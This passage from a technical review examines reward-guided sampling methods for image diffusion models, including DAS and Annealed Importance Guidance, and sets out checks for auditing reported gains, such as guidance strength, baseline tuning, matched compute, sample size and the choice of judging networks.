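Here $p$ is the probability of the step under the unguided model, $m$ is its probability under the guided one, and $\hat r$ is the reward of the clean estimate. The exponential gives more weight to particles whose reward is rising. The ratio $p/m$ lowers the weight of a particle that took a step only because the reward pushed it there, a correction that ordinary guidance lacks.

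Tempering keeps the reward from determining which particles survive while the clean estimates are still blurry. Kim and colleagues prove that DAS samples exactly from the tilted distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles, and that tempering never increases their upper bound on its error. In practice, the number of particles is small. Zhai and colleagues ran DAS in its default configuration with 8 particles, which takes roughly eight times the computation of one guided sample.

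Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic predictor or PickScore. They plotted the target reward against two held-out scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and two measures of diversity, the variety of CLIP features and the average LPIPS distance between images, which allows methods to be compared at similar rewards. DAS matched or exceeded the target reward of two fine-tuning methods, DDPO and AlignProp, while keeping held-out scores and diversity close to those of three gradient-guidance methods, DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD.

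The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative than the comparison with guidance, because DAS and fine-tuning reached similar target rewards. The guidance methods reached lower ones, which Kim and colleagues describe as under-optimisation. To show that DAS improves on guidance with equal compute, an evaluator would have to let DPS generate eight images and keep the best. When PickScore is the target reward, ImageReward is the more independent check.

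These results have some outside support. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) used DAS as a baseline and reports reproducing the original paper's numbers. It describes DAS as TDS with an added tempering schedule. TDS is a population method that Yoon and colleagues also tested.

Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with DAS and three other methods at equal running time. FK Steering selects among particles without gradients, and CoDe picks the best of several continuations after each block of steps. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred MIRA on the 45 animal prompts.

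| MIRA against | Aesthetic reward | Darkness reward | Brightness reward | Peak memory of the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering, 16 particles | 58% | 76% | 73% | 20.6 GB |
| DAS, 8 particles | 38% | 78% | 80% | 23.9 GB |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 56% | 73% | 78% | 24.5 GB |
| Best of 50 | 53% | 80% | 82% | 2.6 GB |

MIRA needed 9.0 GB. With 45 prompts, a win rate between about 35% and 65% is consistent with no difference, so the aesthetic results don't show that any method is better. DAS was the only rival that beat MIRA. MIRA won easily on darkness and brightness. A sampler that stays close to the base model should do badly on these rewards, since an accurate sample from the tilted distribution would rarely be nearly black unless the reward weight were very high.

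DAS can't fix a faulty scorer either, because its weights use the same reward model as its gradient.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

An older method applies a similar idea to a model that has already been fine-tuned on a reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the observation that early sampling steps settle the composition and later ones add detail. Their Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) mixes the predictions of the base model and the fine-tuned one:

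$$\gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}}(x_t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\, f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ on the base model falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the end of sampling. The composition therefore comes from the base model, which can produce many different ones, and the fine-tuned model completes the image. Running two models at each step roughly doubles the number of network passes.

Unlike most of the work above, this paper compares full curves and includes a way of turning the reward down. Its fine-tuning adds separate weights, called LoRA weights, to the base model. Multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the fine-tuning without retraining. Jena and colleagues varied this multiplier, the schedule $\gamma$, and the strength of a KL penalty during fine-tuning. The KL curve took by far the most compute, since each of its eight points required a new 32-GPU-hour training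 run.

The AIG experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, fine-tuned on PickScore or HPSv2, and measured diversity on 40 prompts with 50 images each. The reference images came from the base model, so FID here measures drift from that model, not realism. AIG had the best trade-off between reward and diversity on every measure. Scaling down the LoRA weights, which weakens the fine-tuning, came close on FID but did worse on variety, with lower recall and a larger difference in spread, especially on SDXL.

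Spectral distance, the measure of spread, compares the sorted variances of the image features and ignores any shift in their average. It therefore doesn't penalise a wanted change of style, but it also can't detect a shift to the wrong style or subject. A high diversity score is thus not evidence against most on-manifold exploitation.

Damping, DAS and AIG all weaken the reward early in sampling. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with preference rewards, where guidance worked best when it stopped a quarter of the way through. The difference may arise because their flow map gives the reward model a finished image even at high noise, which makes early gradients fairly reliable, whereas clean estimates are at their worst then. But Dandapanthula and Boffi also used a flow map, on FLUX.1, and still favoured damping. Running both schedules on the same model at equal reward would help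 settle the question.

Jena and colleagues also ran a survey with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. People preferred AIG to the unregularised fine-tuned model for diversity and image quality, and saw no loss in how well images matched the prompt. The survey didn't include the model with scaled LoRA weights, which needs less compute, so it can't show whether people would notice AIG's advantage over that model.

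## Auditing a reported improvement

Many published comparisons leave out an alternative that needs less computation, as Jena and colleagues' survey did. Readers can often find such gaps from the results table and the settings used to produce it, without rerunning the experiments. Useful checks cover guidance strength, baseline tuning, computation, sample size, the network used to judge the images, and the choice of example images.

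### One strength per method

A table with one row per method shows a single point on each reward–realism curve, so a remedy's samples can look more realistic just because its row has a lower reward. Giving every method the same nominal strength doesn't fix this, because strengths aren't comparable across methods.

Lee and Lee's painting-style experiment shows how much this can matter. The table gives their results for SiT and JiT-H, with 400 images per setting. The last column gives the share of images in which a classifier still recognised the original subject.

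| Model and strength | Style distance (lower is closer) | Subject recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SiT, 1 | 5.486 | 85.0% |
| SiT, 4 | 5.316 | 71.3% |
| SiT, 10 | 5.250 | 38.3% |
| JiT-H, 10 | 5.484 | 80.0% |
| JiT-H, 25 | 5.345 | 63.5% |
| JiT-H, 50 | 5.261 | 49.5% |

At strength 10, JiT-H seems to preserve the subject twice as often as SiT, a gap Lee and Lee point out in their text, but SiT's images are much closer to the target style at that strength. At a style distance of about 5.485, SiT keeps the subject in 85% of images and JiT-H in 80%. At 5.345, SiT would keep it in about 74% by interpolation, compared with 63.5% for JiT-H. JiT-H leads only under the strongest guidance, by about 6 points. Lee and Lee also plot the full curves and acknowledge that they overlap at moderate guidance, so a careful reader can reach the right conclusion, which a table of only the strength-10 rows would have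 hidden.

### Baselines at their default settings

Researchers often tune their own method and run the baseline at its published default settings. The new method then benefits from the tuning as well as from its design.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) measures this effect for eight methods that modify or add to classifier-free guidance, which uses no reward model. At each step, the network predicts the noise with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_u$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

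$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_u + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

The number $\omega$ is the guidance scale. The paper's main tests use the model SDXL with a default scale of 5.5.

Most of the scorers tested give higher marks to images made at larger guidance scales. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPSv2 score rises from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.60 at 20, even though guidance that strong oversaturates images and adds artefacts. Colour explains at least part of this. In a test that changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores both rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. The evidence on PickScore is less clear, because the paper's plot shows it as free of the bias, but the discussion counts it among the biased scorers.

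A new method could therefore score well simply by pushing harder. To test for this, the paper calculates each method's effective scale:

1. At each step, take the method's noise prediction $\epsilon^*$ and subtract $\epsilon_u$ to get its total push. If the method changes the noisy state instead of the prediction, work out the implied prediction from two successive states.
2. Split the push into a part along $\Delta = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_u$ and a part perpendicular to it. The effective scale is the length of the first part divided by the length of $\Delta$.
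3. Average the effective scale over the sampling steps.
4. Generate images with plain guidance at that average scale, and count how often the method beats them.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, if $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and the push is $(16, 3)$, the effective scale is 8. Plain guidance can't reproduce the leftover $(0, 3)$ at any scale.

The table shows win rates against plain guidance on 3,200 prompts, first at a scale of 5.5 and then at the method's effective scale. The last column is the average across five scorers: HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and an aesthetic predictor.

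| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2, before and after | ImageReward, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.41 | 91% → 72% | 74% → 60% | 70% → 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.08 | 83% → 66% | 67% → 57% | 61% → 53% |
| SAG | 7.36 | 80% → 64% | 54% → 42% | 60% → 53% |
| PAG | 5.96 | 68% → 65% | 51% → 49% | 53% → 51% |
| SEG | 6.07 | 70% → 66% | 54% → 50% | 52% → 49% |
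| TDG | 8.31 | 67% → 47% | 61% → 51% | 56% → 48% |
| FreeU | 7.38 | 63% → 50% | 55% → 50% | 47% → 42% |
| APG | 13.29 | 18% → 19% | 38% → 39% | 41% → 41% |

Before the adjustment, six of the eight methods beat plain guidance on average. Afterwards, only Z-Sampling has a clear lead. It denoises, adds noise back and denoises again, with a different guidance scale in each direction. CFG++, which reformulates classifier-free guidance, and SAG, which steers away from a prediction made with blurred attention maps, still lead by about 3 points.

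TDG is a decoy built to show how easy it is to win under the usual rules. It replaces half the words in the prompt with blanks and steers away from the resulting weak prediction as well as the usual one. Its formula also multiplies the ordinary scale by 1.8, from 5.5 to 9.9, and divides the result between the two directions. A grid search picked TDG's settings by their HPSv2 win rate against plain guidance at 5.5. TDG was therefore tuned while the baseline was not, and the metric used to compare them had already been used to choose TDG's settings. Its 67% win rate fell to 47% once plain guidance could also use a larger scale.

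A larger scale can bring some real improvement. On GenEval, which checks objects, counts and colours, plain guidance scored 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at the eight methods' effective scales. Three methods beat plain guidance at equal scale, but by at most 1.1 points. One of them was TDG, so the decoy may add some value, but not much beyond what a larger scale provides.

Z-Sampling's remaining lead also doesn't establish that its images are better. On 30,000 COCO prompts, it had a higher HPSv2 score than plain guidance at the same effective scale (29.56 against 29.22) but a worse FID (17.32 against 14.21). An improvement measured on an older model may not carry over to a newer one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Z-Sampling's average win rate against default guidance was only 42% on one prompt set and 46% on another.

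Some of the paper's numbers need checking. APG, a projection method that reduces oversaturation, won only 20% of HPSv2 comparisons on a set of 100 prompts, yet its mean HPSv2 on the same set was higher than plain guidance's (28.70 against 28.51). An error seems more likely than a few very high-scoring images raising the mean. Plain guidance also has a worse FID at a scale of 8.99 (16.07) than at 10.81 (14.21), the opposite of the usual trend. Neither problem affects the main result, which appears across several prompt sets and two of the three text-to-image models.

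The bias can lower a good remedy's score as well as raise a bad one's. APG's low scores may partly reflect its less saturated images. A remedy for reward guidance that removes garish colour could similarly score lower on HPSv2 and ImageReward while producing better pictures.

The same calculation applies to reward gradients. If a remedy adds a push $u_t$ to an ordinary step and $g_t$ is the reward gradient, its effective strength is $\langle u_t, g_t\rangle / \|g_t\|^2$. For DSG with $w = 0.1$ on a 256×256 image, the push along the gradient is about $49\sigma_t$ long, so the effective strength is about $49\sigma_t/\|g_t\|$. Running unconstrained guidance at that strength in every step would show whether the shell itself helps or whether only the size of the push matters. No such test appears to have been published. The test would complement a matched-reward comparison but not replace it,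 because two methods with equal effective strength can still reach different rewards.

### Unequal computation

Extra network passes can improve almost any sampler, so a remedy may score better only because it uses more of them. Papers often report sampling steps, which can hide the difference. In *Guidance Matters*, TDG with 16 steps performs about as well as plain guidance with 20, but it uses 48 passes rather than 40 because it makes three predictions per step instead of two.

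Lee and Lee give three examples of unmatched computation: LGD with 20 random samples per step, TFG with up to 16 times as many passes because it repeats steps, and DAS with several particles. The LGD figure probably overstates the extra computation, because LGD draws its samples around a single clean estimate and so repeats only the loss calculation, not the more expensive diffusion pass.

Models with the same NFE can still need different amounts of compute. Lee and Lee set their own models to about 100 passes, but one pass through JiT-H takes 182 billion operations and one through DiT takes 119 billion. DiT also needs extra compute to decode its compressed image at every guided step. Comparing seconds per image on the same hardware is less likely to mislead.

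A simple test is to generate several images with the baseline in the same running time and keep the best one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which this approach matched several sampling-time methods. It also cites evidence that selection can overfit to the scorer that picks the image, so a different scorer has to judge the selected image. According to the same paper, Wang and Ying found that the gains from fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 by reinforcement learning shrink or reverse when the best image is selected from enough base-model samples.

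### Samples, judges and pictures

Small samples inflate FID and can favour a method whose output has collapsed, so the first thing to check is how many images were used to compute the FID in each row. If the numbers differ between rows, the FIDs aren't comparable.

The second thing to check is which network computed the match score. If the same network also steered the sampler, as in FreeDoM and MPGD, the score can't reveal exploitation. A reader can usually find out by comparing the networks in the loss function with those in the description of the metrics.

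Example pictures are harder to audit because the reader never sees the rejected ones. If a method produces a good image 20% of the time, an author who generates ten images per prompt has an 89% chance of getting at least one good one. There seems to be no documented case of a researcher choosing pictures to make a guidance remedy look better, but that may only mean that nobody can check.

Stating how example images were selected solves most of the problem of cherry-picking. Lee and Lee show 15 randomly drawn images per species, so readers can see that DiT repeats the same poses. It also helps to report how often an effect occurs. In *Guidance Matters*, HPSv2 rose significantly with saturation for 15 of 20 generated prompts, whereas the astronaut example alone suggests that HPSv2 always rises with the guidance scale.

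### What 17 guidance papers reported

Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on training-free guidance from 2022 to 2025. Five of them, including SAG, PAG and CFG++, change classifier-free guidance or the network's attention without using a reward or measurement. The table separates these five from the 12 that steer with a reward, loss or measurement, a split calculated from Lee and Lee's entries.

| Practice | 12 papers with a reward, loss or measurement | 5 other papers |
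|---|---|---|
| Full sweep of guidance strength | 1 (TFG) | 3 (SAG, PAG, SEG) |
| Precision and recall | 0 | 2 (SAG, PAG) |
| Fully matched network passes | 0 | 3 (SAG, PAG, NAG) |
| 50,000 images for every FID | 0 | 2 (SAG, PAG) |

Almost all the good practice is therefore in papers about a different kind of guidance. Among the 12 papers closest to reward guidance, only one varied guidance strength systematically, and none fully matched computation. Lee and Lee also point out that MPGD and CFG++ mention the manifold in their titles but report neither precision nor recall.

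Lee and Lee's survey is inconsistent in several places. They write that most papers used 1,000 to 2,048 images for FID or KID, but their table shows this for only six of 17. Five papers give no number, and the other six used more. They count four papers with full sweeps in one place and three in another, where they omit SEG, which is ticked in both tables. They also write that no paper combines a sweep with metrics such as precision and recall, but their table lists both for SAG and PAG. They may have meant the narrower claim that no paper reports precision and recall at every strength.

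Kawar and colleagues had already reported precision and recall at every guidance strength in 2022, but the survey excludes their work because they trained their own classifier.

The columns also miss some useful evidence. DAS gets no tick for any metric, although Kim and colleagues plotted its target reward against held-out scores and diversity. The survey is a reasonable guide to how rarely papers report sweeps and matched computation, but anyone using an entry to criticise a particular method should first check it against the original paper.

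### The face-guidance table, check by check

DiffRGD has the best value in every column of Liao and colleagues' face-guidance table, which compares it with FreeDoM, DSG and ADMMDiff on three tasks. The checks support a more limited conclusion.

| Check | What Liao and colleagues did | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | One setting per method, plus a sweep of DSG and DiffRGD on segmentation | The trade-off is unknown for sketch and identity |
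| Tuning | Published settings for baselines where available, otherwise the best-performing ones | Some baselines may be weak in this setting |
| Computation | 16.2 seconds per image for DiffRGD on segmentation, 4.4 for DSG | DSG could make three or four images in the same time |
| Sample size | 150 images per method, resampled 100 times | FID values are inflated, and small gaps are unreliable |
| Judge | Apparently the same network for steering and scoring in each task | The match scores can't reveal exploitation |
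| Pictures | Example faces for each task | They illustrate the averages but add little evidence |

DiffRGD takes longer than DSG because it makes more passes at each guided step. It makes one forward pass to find the predicted mean, then three forward and three backward passes to search the shell, while DSG makes one forward and one backward pass. The ratio of seven passes to two is 3.5, close to the measured time ratio of 3.7.

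The significance marks are more revealing than the scores. Liao and colleagues put an asterisk on a DiffRGD result when its lead over the second-best method is significant at the 5% level. Two of its three FID leads have one, but none of its KID leads do:

| Task | DiffRGD, KID | Second-best method, KID |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.026 | 0.028 (DSG) |
| Sketch | 0.012 | 0.014 (ADMMDiff) |
| Identity | 0.011 | 0.014 (DSG and ADMMDiff) |

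KID is the more trustworthy of the two at 150 images, because its estimate is unbiased. If Liao and colleagues tested KID for significance, the missing asterisks mean that DiffRGD's lead in realism over the next-best method could be chance in all three tasks. Resampling doesn't add information, because all 100 runs draw on the same 150 images. If the test treated those runs as independent observations, it would find significance too easily, and the missing asterisks on KID would give even more reason to doubt the lead.

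The table also has no unguided row, so a reader can't tell how much of DiffRGD's segmentation FID of 96.10 comes from guidance and how much from the small sample. In the sweep, DiffRGD at its weakest strength still had an FID of 80.73 with 100 images, so much of the 96.10 probably has little to do with strong guidance. The table leaves out MPGD too, so it doesn't show whether projection works better than a shell on these tasks.

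Some of the reported conclusions hold. DiffRGD almost certainly beats FreeDoM as configured, because its match scores are better and its KID is 29% to 66% lower across the three tasks. Weakening FreeDoM's guidance would not change this, because its match scores are already worse and would fall further. However, a retuned FreeDoM with the same running time might do much better. DiffRGD also does at least as well as ADMMDiff in about a third of the time.

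The comparison with DSG is good evidence only for segmentation. There, linear interpolation of the sweep puts DiffRGD's FID about 27 to 44 points below DSG's at equal mIoU, depending on the mIoU chosen. But DiffRGD uses more than three times as much computation as DSG, and the same network is used for steering and evaluation. The table therefore can't establish that DiffRGD exploits its reward less than DSG does, or that the shell is the reason for its lead.

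### What a sound report contains

- A reward–realism curve for each method, including an unguided point and a simple baseline with weaker guidance.
- Equal tuning effort for the remedy and the baseline, using a score that doesn't appear in the final results.
- Seconds per image and the number of network passes, with a best-of-n baseline at equal time.
- The same number of images in every row, the reference set, and KID as well as FID when there are fewer than several thousand images.
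- The name of every steering and judging network, and at least one judge with a different backbone and training data.
- A measure of variety, such as recall, at each strength.
- Human ratings at matched reward, or at least one scorer that doesn't favour saturated images.
- Example pictures from random seeds, with the selection rule stated and the failures left in.
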